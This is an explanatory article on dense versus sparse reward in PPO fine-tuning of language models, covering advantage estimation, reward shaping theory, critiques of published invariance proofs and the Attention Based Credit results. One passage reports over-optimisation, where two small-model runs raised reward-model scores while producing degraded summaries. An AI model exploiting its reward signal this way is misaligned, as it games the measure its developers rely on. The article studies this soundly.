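# Dense versus sparse reward in PPO fine-tuning of language models: what the reported gains show

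## How PPO fine-tuning turns one score into per-token updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model toward answers that people prefer. Its classic form has three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then collect comparisons, in which a person picks between two answers to the same prompt, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the picks. Finally, they have the language model write its own answers and adjust it to raise the reward model's scores. For years the standard algorithm for that last stage was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which a team at OpenAI published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

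The reward model takes a whole answer and returns one number, but PPO updates the language model token by token, and an answer may run to hundreds of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model emits one at a time). The usual method assigns the entire score to the last token, which is called an end-of-sequence reward, or sparse reward. Since 2024 several groups have proposed a dense reward, which gives non-zero credit to many tokens or segments within a response, and have reported faster learning, steadier training and better final models. It is hard to tell whether density itself produced those gains without knowing the rest of the training setup, because every such run also includes a penalty for drift, a learned predictor of reward and several rescaling steps, each of which can affect the result.

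### The reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Write $R(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Reward-model training minimises $-\log \sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$ over the collected comparisons. If one response scores one point higher than another, the predicted probability that it is preferred is about 73%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the scale has no natural zero. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, shifted the scores so that the human-written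 reference summaries averaged 0.

The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top. That layer converts the network's internal state at the last token, normally the end-of-sequence token, into a single number. The same layer can be applied earlier in the response, which yields a prefix score, the number that the reward model outputs after reading only the first part. But the training loss did not include those earlier outputs, and Huang and colleagues treat only the final value as valid. In an example they print, the layer gives −4.87 after the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. They found that the earlier values were almost always negative, whichever model had written the text.

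### Tokens as actions, and the four networks

A language model's response can be treated as one action or as a sequence of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents the standard RLHF problem as a single decision, in which the prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and one reward follows. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a one-step problem a bandit, so the end-of-sequence score is called a "bandit reward". If each token is treated as an action instead, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token $y_t$, and appending that token gives the next state. PPO code for language models works at this token level, even when the reward has the bandit form.

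PPO fine-tuning uses four networks. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before PPO training began. The reward model, also frozen, scores finished responses. The critic, or value model, is trained alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come from an unfinished response; its output for state $s_t$ is $V(s_t)$. The policy and critic are often two output layers on a shared body, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, so there may be fewer than four separate networks in memory. Huang and colleagues initialize the critic from the reward model's weights, as does the PPO recipe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

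### The reward at each token

If $T$ is the position of the last token, the usual reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \mathbf{1}[t=T]\; R(x,y).$$

The left-hand term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This penalty, weighted by $\beta$, lowers the reward when the policy gives a token more probability than the reference model would. The right-hand term is the reward model's score, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ restricts it to the last token. The same split appears in *Back to Basics* (2024) and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so it has remained the default description.

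Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the reference model gave 0.25, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the value in Huang and colleagues' runs. The reward for that token is −0.05 × log 2, or about −0.035. With the two probabilities swapped, it is +0.035, so the KL penalty can be a small bonus at a single token, although it can't be one on average over the policy's own samples. By comparison, in one summary for which Huang and colleagues plot every reward, the score at the end is 4.50 and all the other values are KL terms.

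So even under a "sparse" reward, nearly every token already receives a non-zero signal, but for most tokens that signal contains no information about quality. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) write in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the token-level KL term "offers no information" on how to raise the reward model's score and acts only as a regulariser. The term can still shape training, because it penalises drift from the reference model and tends to penalise longer responses more in total, since expected KL is never negative at any step. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) identifies this length effect as a possible obstacle to learning long chains of reasoning.

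### From rewards to advantages

PPO does not weight a token's update by its reward directly. It uses the advantage, which is how much better the token turned out than the critic expected. The building block is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

the reward just received plus the critic's new forecast, minus its old forecast. After the last token there is nothing left to forecast, so the new forecast is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. RLHF practice sets it to 1, as *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) records, and a token late in the answer then counts as much as an early one.

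A single $\delta_t$ looks only one token ahead. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding up the later errors as well, with weights that shrink geometrically:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is the one-step error alone, which has little noise but is biased by any error in the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic's intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the reward that followed minus the forecast at token $t$. This estimate is much noisier but unbiased, however poor the critic is. Values in between trade bias against noise. Lowering $\gamma$ biases the policy update even with a perfect critic, whereas lowering $\lambda$ does so only when the critic is wrong.

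An illustration in Lambert's book shows six critic forecasts along one response whose final score is 0.73. If we ignore the KL terms and set $\gamma = 1$, the formulas give the remaining rows below.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $r_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Critic's forecast $V(s_t)$ | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Error $\delta_t$ | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
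| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Only the sixth token receives a reward, which is the whole score, but the first five tokens have positive advantages. The sixth has an advantage of zero because the critic had already predicted the score. The critic therefore already distributes credit among the tokens, and how well it does so depends on its predictions. If it had predicted 0.45 at every token, the only error would be the 0.28 at the end. With λ = 1, all six tokens would then receive the same advantage. With λ = 0.95, the first would receive 0.22 and the last 0.28, and the ordering would reflect only position. This fading is much stronger in longer answers. An error at the end of a 53-token summary reaches the first token with weight $0.95^{52}$, about 7%.

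Some newer algorithms drop the critic and give every token of a response the same advantage, so comparisons of sparse and dense rewards under PPO may not apply to them.

### The clipped update

PPO samples a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on it. To stop the later steps from running away from the data, it tracks how far each token's probability has moved since sampling. With $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that wrote the batch,

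$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

and training maximises the average of $L_t$ over tokens. In plain words: raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage, lower it for tokens with a negative one, and stop pushing once the change exceeds a fraction $\varepsilon$. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, got their best results with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. A token that had probability 0.10 at sampling and a positive advantage gets no further push from that batch beyond 0.12; with a negative advantage the push ends below 0.08. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the clip does not apply and the correction goes through in full.

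Clipping restrains how far the policy moves from the one that generated the batch during each round of updates, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the frozen reference model over the whole run.

The critic trains alongside the policy, minimizing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed each token. Implementations also add rescaling steps that are seldom described in a paper's main text. For example, Huang and colleagues subtract the mean from the advantages and divide by their standard deviation before the policy update, and they give a fixed score of −1 to any response that never reaches an end-of-sequence token.

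### Where a dense reward goes in

A dense reward changes one term of the per-token formula. In place of the indicator times the full score stands a share $\tilde{r}_t$ for each token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \tilde{r}_t .$$

*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes this substitution and leaves the KL term, GAE and the clipped objective unchanged. This may help because each share of the reward is given close to the token responsible for it, so training depends less on the critic to propagate the reward signal to earlier tokens.

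Splitting the score across tokens can leave the code around the formula unchanged, but it changes the critic's target, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. With an end-of-sequence reward, and ignoring KL, that target is the full score at every token. When the score is split into shares, the target at each token is the sum of the shares from that token on, so at the last token it is only the last share. A critic copied from the reward model starts with errors in both cases. As Huang and colleagues point out, its first outputs are the reward model's own prefix scores, which are negative at most tokens before the end. How far these outputs are from the target at each token depends on which reward is used. A comparison that changes the reward but keeps the same starting weights therefore also changes the critic's starting error, which could help or hurt.

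Papers also use the word "dense" for different operations. One is reward redistribution, which keeps the reward model frozen and splits its score for a finished response over the tokens. The shares add up to the original score, or differ from it in total only by a constant for the prompt. Chan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this, with different rules for the split. Comparing redistributed reward with sparse reward comes closest to isolating the effect of density, because each whole response receives the same total reward in both arms, up to that constant.

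Retraining the reward model to score smaller units is a larger change. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) trains a reward model to score segments, which are short runs of tokens that form a unit of meaning. It learns from ordinary comparisons between whole responses, using the average of the segment scores in the Bradley-Terry loss, and then passes the individual scores to PPO. The new model may rank whole responses differently from the old one, so a higher win rate could come entirely from the changed ranking rather than from the more closely spaced rewards.

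"Dense" sometimes also describes a graded score rather than a pass-or-fail one. A checker for maths problems returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, whereas a learned reward model might return 0.73. The graded score distinguishes between responses that the checker scores the same, but it still arrives only once, at the last token, so it is sparse for credit assignment. Evidence that graded scores beat binary ones therefore doesn't show whether splitting a score over tokens helps.

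### Measuring "faster, steadier, better"

Chan and colleagues make three claims that need to be measured separately: their method speeds up learning, stabilises training and, in practical cases, may lead to better local optima.

The natural measure of speed is the number of training steps, or sampled responses, a run needs to reach a given reward. That reward has to be the original whole-response score for both dense-reward and sparse-reward runs, because a method can inflate the sum of shaped per-token rewards by adding shares on top of the original score. Speed is also a poor guide to where a run ends up. In the paper that introduced PPO, Schulman and colleagues compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 on average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 on average reward over the last 100 episodes.

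Training is steady when results vary little across random seeds and few runs fail outright. Checking this takes repeated runs, so one smooth curve is weak evidence. Huang and colleagues trained each of three model sizes with four seeds. Two runs of their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85 and ended with higher total reward than the model's other runs, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, chose their summaries over the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some summaries were whole sentences with the spaces removed. On a plot of reward alone, these two failed runs would look like the best of the set. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward-model score rises while the quality of the text falls.

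Researchers therefore usually measure final quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's. The best model in the same study, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the human reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The choice of judge affects the result. Li and colleagues report both a win rate according to the reward model and an evaluation by GPT-4, and only the GPT-4 evaluation is independent of the score that training increased.

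## What theory predicts when the same total is spread over tokens

If each finished response keeps its total score and only the timing of the reward changes, the best policies should stay the same, and any difference between two runs must come from how they learn. One way of splitting the score is equivalent to changing the critic's value estimates.

### A four-token example

In a four-token example, the reward model outputs 0 after reading only the prompt, then 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 as the tokens arrive, so the finished response scores 0.8. An end-of-sequence reward gives the whole 0.8 to the fourth token. Li and colleagues give each token the change in the reward model's output when that token is added. Splitting the score equally gives each token 0.2. Chan and colleagues split the score in proportion to the reward model's attention, the weight its last layer places on each token when it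 computes the final score. In this example, those weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1.

The advantages below assume γ = 1, λ = 0.95, no KL term and a critic that outputs zero everywhere.

| Split of the score | Rewards, tokens 1 to 4 | Advantages, tokens 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| End of sequence | 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | 0.686, 0.722, 0.760, 0.800 |
| Prefix differences | 0.2, 0.7, −0.4, 0.3 | 0.761, 0.591, −0.115, 0.300 |
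| Equal shares | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.742, 0.571, 0.390, 0.200 |
| Attention shares | 0.08, 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.749, 0.704, 0.236, 0.080 |

With a zero critic, each temporal-difference error equals the reward at that token, so we can compute the advantages backwards from the last token. Under prefix differences, the third token's advantage is −0.4 + 0.95 × 0.3 = −0.115. The rewards total 0.8 in all four rows, yet PPO would make the third token less likely under prefix differences and more likely in the other three rows.

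The numbers in this example and the consequences worked out from them are derived from the PPO formulas, not taken from published findings. Results from the literature are given with their authors' names.

### Two results on what leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the standard theorem on adding rewards without changing the goal. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add to every step

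$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This extra reward is a form of potential-based shaping, so a policy is optimal with it exactly when it is optimal without it. When γ = 1, this is because the intermediate potentials cancel over a whole episode, and the extra reward adds up to the final potential minus the initial one. The initial potential depends only on the prompt, which the policy doesn't choose. If the final potential is the same for every response, the policy cannot change the total extra reward it receives.

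The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and the discount in F to match the one in the objective. Without discounting, every episode must also end in an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves, whose potential is zero by convention. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy. In text generation, more is known about the environment, since choosing a token appends it to the text. A split that isn't potential-based can therefore still be safe, but showing this requires a different argument.

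*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) defines two decision processes as return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Return-equivalent processes have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy maximises the expected total. Splitting a finished response's score into shares that add back up to it meets this definition, since the total stays the same for every response and not only in expectation. All four rows of the table qualify. A split whose total is off by a constant for each prompt also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because it shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount.

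Return equivalence guarantees the same optimum only when rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). At γ = 0.9, the end-of-sequence reward in the example is worth 0.58 at the first token and the equal shares are worth 0.69, and the gap depends on the length of the response. RLHF runs usually set γ to 1, so this is seldom a practical concern. Adding a KL penalty does not break the equivalence, because the regularised objective is the expected total score minus β times the total KL, and spreading the score changes neither term.

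Neither result implies faster learning. To address speed, Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution *optimal* if it makes the expected future reward zero at every step. They prove that such a redistribution rewards each action with the difference between two consecutive Q-values. A Q-value is the expected total reward still to come after taking a given action in a given state. In text, where the next state is the old one plus a token, that difference is the rise or fall in expected final score caused by the token. This is the token's true advantage, and a critic that always outputs zero would be correct under these rewards.

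The same researchers tested an approximate version of redistribution with PPO, training a separate network to estimate how much of the total reward each step should receive. They used 52 Atari games with three random seeds each, and redistribution did better on a modest majority. PPO with redistributed rewards learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20, while final scores favored redistribution on 29 games and plain PPO on 23. The gains were clearest on four games that the researchers had picked for their delayed rewards. They warn that redistribution may introduce spurious reward signals.

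### Prefix differences are a change of critic

Li and colleagues' split fits the shaping theorem if the potential Φ is the prefix score while the response is unfinished and zero once it is finished. Adding the shaping term to the end-of-sequence reward then gives 0.2, 0.7 and −0.4 for the first three tokens and 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the last, which match the prefix differences. The potential has to drop to zero at the end because if it stayed at 0.8, the shaped rewards would add up to 1.6 instead of 0.8.

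Now put the shaped reward $\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ into the temporal-difference error, with γ = 1 and any critic V:

$$\tilde\delta_t = \tilde r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = r_t + \big[V+\Phi\big](s_{t+1}) - \big[V+\Phi\big](s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the error of an end-of-sequence run whose critic outputs V + Φ. If V = 0, the critic's output is the prefix score. In the example, an end-of-sequence run whose critic outputs 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 before the four tokens has errors of 0.2, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.3, and its advantages match the table's second row for every λ. The KL terms are the same on both sides, so including them changes nothing. Li and colleagues sometimes mix the two rewards, weighting the prefix differences by $\beta_c$ and the end-of-sequence score by $1 - \beta_c$. By the same algebra, this is an end-of-sequence run with $\beta_c$ times the prefix score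 added to the critic's output.

In the paper that introduced GAE, Schulman and colleagues showed that using the critic as the potential and summing the shaped rewards with a steeper discount of γλ gives exactly the GAE advantage. Any PPO run with a critic therefore already uses shaped rewards. Prefix differences add a second, frozen potential to the one PPO is learning.

In simpler settings, the equivalence can last for the whole of training. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, Wiewiora (2011) compared two Q-learning agents that keep a table of Q-values. One received shaping rewards, while the other instead started with Q-values that were higher by Φ(s) in every state. Given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts at every update. If the agents choose actions according to differences between Q-values,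 as nearly all do, they also behave identically. Wiewiora extended the result to other temporal-difference methods, including those with eligibility traces, which are the counterpart of λ.

A language model's critic is a neural network, so shaping matches initialisation exactly only at the start. The shaped critic V is trained to predict the score minus the prefix score Φ, so its squared error equals that of V + Φ trained to predict the full score. But a gradient step changes the two networks differently. In the shaped run, the prefix score stays frozen and the critic learns a correction to it, whereas a critic initialised to produce prefix scores can overwrite them. Wiewiora left open whether shaping has an extra benefit for learners with a restricted representation of the state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the match "unrealistically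 strict", since the proof assumes the same sequence of samples in both runs.

Initial Q-values can matter as much as the potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential, the true optimal value of each square. How easily the agent recognised good moves still depended entirely on the initial Q-values.

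In PPO, an end-of-sequence run that copies its critic from the reward model therefore starts with roughly the same advantages as a prefix-difference run with a zero critic. If the prefix-difference run also copies its critic from the reward model, the prefix scores count twice. In the example, its errors become 0.4, 1.4, −0.8 and −0.2. The last token now has a negative advantage, even though it raised the prefix score from 0.5 to 0.8. Training can correct this, but using the same initialisation in both runs is not a neutral choice.

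If each run has a perfect critic for its own rewards, the shaped critic is lower by exactly Φ, so the temporal-difference errors are identical and so are the updates. Prefix differences can therefore help only while the critic is imperfect, or through processing steps that treat several small rewards differently from one large one.

Reward scaling and reward clipping are steps of that kind. Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention that the original PPO setup for Atari replaced each reward by its sign. In the example, that rule would change the equal totals to 1 for the end-of-sequence reward, 2 for the prefix differences and 4 for the equal shares. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation would also make the totals unequal. Over these four tokens, the total of 0.8 would become about 2.3 for the end-of-sequence reward and 4.9 for the attention shares. If the KL penalty were left unscaled,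 it would be roughly half as strong relative to the reward in the attention run as in the end-of-sequence run. PPO's clipping of probability ratios isn't a concern here, because equal advantages lead to equal clipping.

A falling value loss (the critic's squared error) is weak evidence that a dense reward has improved the critic, though Chan and colleagues offer it as one explanation of their results. Spreading the score over tokens shrinks the critic's targets, which lowers the loss even if the critic has learned nothing. In the example, a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.64 with the end-of-sequence reward and about 0.3 with each of the other splits.

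### Why λ below 1 matters

At λ = 0.95, the weight on an end-of-sequence score shrinks by 5% for each token back from the end. If a response scores 0.8, a token 100 places before the end receives about 0.005 directly from the score, because $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006. The rest of that token's training signal comes from changes in the critic's forecasts over the next few dozen tokens. At λ = 0.99, the same token would receive 37% of the score directly.

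People accept this fading because it reduces noise. Schulman and colleagues tested λ on a pole-balancing task, averaging over 21 seeds. The best values were between 0.92 and 0.99, while λ = 0 gave excessive bias and poor performance. Their recommendation depends on the critic learning to forecast reasonably well, which it may not do early in RLHF training or on long responses.

With a poor critic, a dense reward can change the advantages a lot even if it contains no information about which tokens helped. Consider a response of 101 tokens, with a critic stuck at zero and λ = 0.95. The first token's advantage is 0.6% of the score under an end-of-sequence reward and about 20% under equal shares, some 33 times as much. Equal shares raise it only by placing some of the score closer to the early tokens, and they lower the last token's advantage from the whole score to about 1% of it. At λ = 1,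 the first token's advantage would be the full score under either reward. If a dense reward beats a sparse one at λ = 0.95, repeating both runs at λ = 1 would show how much of the gain came from early tokens losing less of the score to discounting by λ.

The fading also weakens the guarantee that rewards with equal totals have the same optimal policies. With a zero critic, GAE at λ = 0.95 is the same as summing the rewards with a discount of 0.95, and rewards with equal undiscounted totals can have different optimal policies once they are discounted. The optimum of the undiscounted problem is unchanged, but the updates don't optimize exactly for it until the critic is accurate.

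For prefix differences, λ also determines how much harm an inaccurate prefix score can do. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) argues that rewards based on partial responses may be inaccurate because such responses lie outside the reward model's training data. Suppose the 0.9 after the second token is such an error. With a zero critic and λ = 1, the third token's advantage is the final score minus the prefix score before that token, 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. The same 0.9 is subtracted whichever third token the policy picks, so it acts as a baseline that adds noise but doesn't bias the average update for that token. At λ = 0, the advantage is −0.4, the prefix score after the third token minus the one before it, and the final 0.8 isn't used. On long responses at λ = 0.95, early tokens are much closer to the λ = 0 case.

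### Checking the published invariance proofs

Chan and colleagues present their attention method as potential-based shaping. Their potential for a prefix is the score of the finished response multiplied by the total attention weight on the tokens so far. In the example, the potential after two tokens is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

Both of those numbers, however, come from the finished response. If sampling had continued the same two tokens into a response that scored 0.3, with half of the attention on those two tokens, the potential would have been 0.15. The same state would then have two potentials, so this Φ is not a function of the state and the theorem doesn't apply. Chan and colleagues observe that the completion of a prefix is deterministic under greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) and propose taking expectations when the model samples. Neither repairs the proof. The theorem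 needs the formula to hold for every possible next token, and under greedy decoding any token other than the top one leads to a different completion, with a different score and different weights. An expected value would be a function of the state for a given policy, but its differences are not the shares that the method assigns.

The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason, return equivalence. The attention weights add up to 1, so the shares add up to the score. Chan and colleagues mix the shares with the end-of-sequence reward. Their proof requires some of that reward to remain, but the total is the same at any mix, so return equivalence also covers the case where none remains. Return equivalence doesn't hold for their first formula, which adds the shares to the full score and so doubles the total. Doubling every total doesn't change which policy is best unless there is a KL penalty,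 in which case it has the same effect as halving β.

Li and colleagues give two arguments for prefix differences. The first is return equivalence. The differences sum to the original score minus the prompt's prefix score, so they conclude that the two problems are not return-equivalent and bring in a separate result about constrained reinforcement learning. But Arjona-Medina and colleagues note in *RUDDER* that the definition of return equivalence extends to expected totals related by any strictly increasing function. A constant shift is such a function, so the first argument works without the separate result. The second argument, potential-based shaping, holds if the potential is set to zero at the end.

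Their claim that prefix differences violate the Markov property is mistaken but harmless. The property requires a reward to depend only on the current state and action, and they argue that each difference also involves the previous prefix. But in text the state is the entire prefix, so the state and the next token together determine both prefix scores. The rewards are therefore Markov, and the ordinary theorem is enough.

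Li and colleagues also suggest that the prompt's own prefix score acts as an optimistic or pessimistic initialisation, encouraging exploration or caution. That idea comes from agents that keep a table of Q-values, where an untried action keeps its high starting value and so the agent tends to try it. PPO's critic stores no values for untried tokens. Subtracting a constant for the prompt lowers the advantage of every possible first token equally and leaves the expected update unchanged, so the suggested effect on exploration doesn't follow from the formulas.

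### Rewards that depend on later tokens

The same policy is best however each response's total reward is spread over its tokens, but PPO computes a token's advantage using only the rewards from that token onwards. Ignoring earlier rewards is normally harmless, since a token can't affect rewards already given. More precisely, Schulman and colleagues state that one can subtract any quantity from a token's advantage without biasing the average update, provided that the quantity depends only on states and actions *before* that token.

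Prefix differences meet this condition because the reward model computes each one from the text so far. Equal shares and attention shares don't, because they are calculated after the response is complete, so the first token's share changes with the choice of the fourth token. PPO leaves the earlier shares out of the fourth token's advantage, so the advantage omits part of that token's effect on the total reward.

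Suppose the policy has written three tokens and can choose between two last tokens. The first gives the response in the example, which scores 0.8, and the last token's share of that score is 0.08. The second gives a response that scores only 0.6, but the reward model places half of its attention on the last token, so that token's share is 0.3. PPO favours the worse response because its last token has the larger reward. The critic can't correct this, because it subtracts the same forecast from both rewards. With prefix differences, the first token's reward would be 0.2 higher than the second's, matching the difference between the two responses' scores.

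Dividing the score equally among tokens causes problems mainly when responses differ in length. If all responses have four tokens, the last token receives a quarter of the correct signal, which is too weak but has the right sign. But suppose that after three tokens the policy can either stop at the fourth, for a score of 0.8, or continue to eight tokens, for a score of 0.4. The remaining reward is 0.2 if it stops and, at λ = 1, five shares of 0.05, or 0.25, if it continues. The update therefore favours the longer response, even though its score is half as high. When scores are negative, the bias is toward stopping early. The KL penalty on the extra tokens may offset some of this, and the size of the effect in real runs has to be measured.

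The problem with setting a token's reward using later tokens was known before anyone applied these methods to language models. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution causal if each expected reward depends only on what has happened up to that step. To find the shares, they preferred differences between successive predictions to attribution methods that use information from later in the sequence, because those methods may produce non-Markov rewards with high variance. They also pointed out that a learner cannot directly use a non-causal reward to select the best action at a given step. Return equivalence still holds for such rewards, but only for a learner that credits every token with the whole total. If the shares are fixed after the sequence is complete, crediting tokens this way at λ = 1 restores the end-of-sequence reward.

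## Controlled test: the score spread by the reward model's attention

In July 2024 Chan and colleagues published their attention method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), with an early controlled comparison of dense and sparse reward. Within each task, the runs differed only in where they placed the reward, and all used the same frozen reward model, total reward per response, PPO settings and KL target.

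Chan and colleagues expected faster and steadier training more than better final models, because the best policies are the same under all of these rewards. That is true, although their published proof of it is flawed. They still thought training might find a better local optimum, since gradient training may never reach the global one.

### Turning attention weights into rewards

A transformer reward model computes its score from the vector at the last token. Each layer updates that vector with a weighted average of information from all the tokens in the text. The weight on token $t$ is

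$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})},$$

where the layer computes the query vector $q$ from the last token and the key vector $k_t$ from token $t$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. A layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, called heads, with different queries and keys. Chan and colleagues take the last layer, average the weights over its heads, and rescale them so that the weights on the response tokens alone add up to 1. If the prompt had 60% of the attention and one response token had 10%, that token's share would be 25%.

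The reward-model part of each token's reward is then

$$\tilde r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\,R(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y).$$

The β in this formula is ABC's mixing weight, not the KL weight written with the same letter elsewhere. A mixing weight of 0 gives the ordinary end-of-sequence reward, and a mixing weight of 1 distributes the whole score by attention. The method adds almost no computation, since the reward model already calculates the attention weights when it scores a response. However, the reward model and the policy must use the same tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), because otherwise the shares would not line up with the policy's actions. This requirement rules out many publicly available reward models.

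Attention in the last layer is an imperfect guide to which tokens contributed to the score. The vector at each token already contains information from the tokens before it, so a large weight on a full stop may reflect the whole sentence. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies a different way to split the score, shows a film-review example where ABC gives the final full stop a large share and important earlier words almost nothing. The paper also reports that ABC tends to concentrate credit near the end of a response. Where that happens, ABC is closer to an end-of-sequence reward than the word "dense" suggests, and early tokens still depend on the critic for most of their signal.

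### Three tasks and two kinds of control

The smallest task was to write positive film reviews. The policy was GPT-2, already fine-tuned on the IMDb review dataset, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's raw score for "positive" minus its raw score for "negative". This reward doesn't come from human comparisons, but the model is small enough that Chan and colleagues could run each method ten times.

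For summarisation, they used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the Reddit posts of the TL;DR dataset and trained a reward model on 92,900 human comparisons. For dialogue, which they describe as a proof of concept, they used a 7-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA that could already follow instructions, and an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons of how helpful two answers were. To fit the two larger policies on a single 48 GB GPU, they compressed the original weights to 4 bits, froze them and trained only small added matrices.

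The most useful control is Uniform, which divides each score equally among the tokens of the response. This makes the reward as dense as possible but gives no information about which tokens mattered. If equal shares did as well as ABC, the attention weights would add nothing. Another control, ABC-D, takes the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. Those weights may pick out important words in general, but they have no direct connection to the score.

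For PPO, Chan and colleagues switched off reward normalisation, scaling and clipping, so those steps could not favour several small rewards over one large one. The KL penalty was less tightly matched because its weight started at 0.2 and then adjusted during training to keep the divergence near a target. Two runs with the same target could therefore have different penalties at the same step. The published settings include γ = 1 but no value for λ, which determines how much of an end-of-sequence score reaches the early tokens directly.

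### Average reward during training

The main results are average rewards over the course of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | ABC | End-of-sequence reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summarisation (GPT-J) | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA 7B) | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

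A score averaged over training depends on both how fast a method learns and how well it ends up. For example, if two runs climb in a straight line from 0 to 8 and then stay there, but one takes the first quarter of training and the other takes the first half, their averages are 7 and 6, although the final policies are equally good. The 1.11-point gap between ABC and sparse reward on film reviews could therefore come entirely from a difference in learning speed.

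There is no clear gain in summarisation. ABC is ahead by 0.15, but the average for the sparse runs lies inside ABC's interval. Chan and colleagues don't state how many runs they made with the two larger models, so it is unclear how much variation between runs the intervals cover.

In dialogue, most of ABC's gain came from spreading the score rather than from weighting it by attention. Equal shares improved on sparse reward by 0.66, about 86% of ABC's improvement of 0.77. The remaining 0.11 is small, though the intervals for equal shares and ABC don't overlap.

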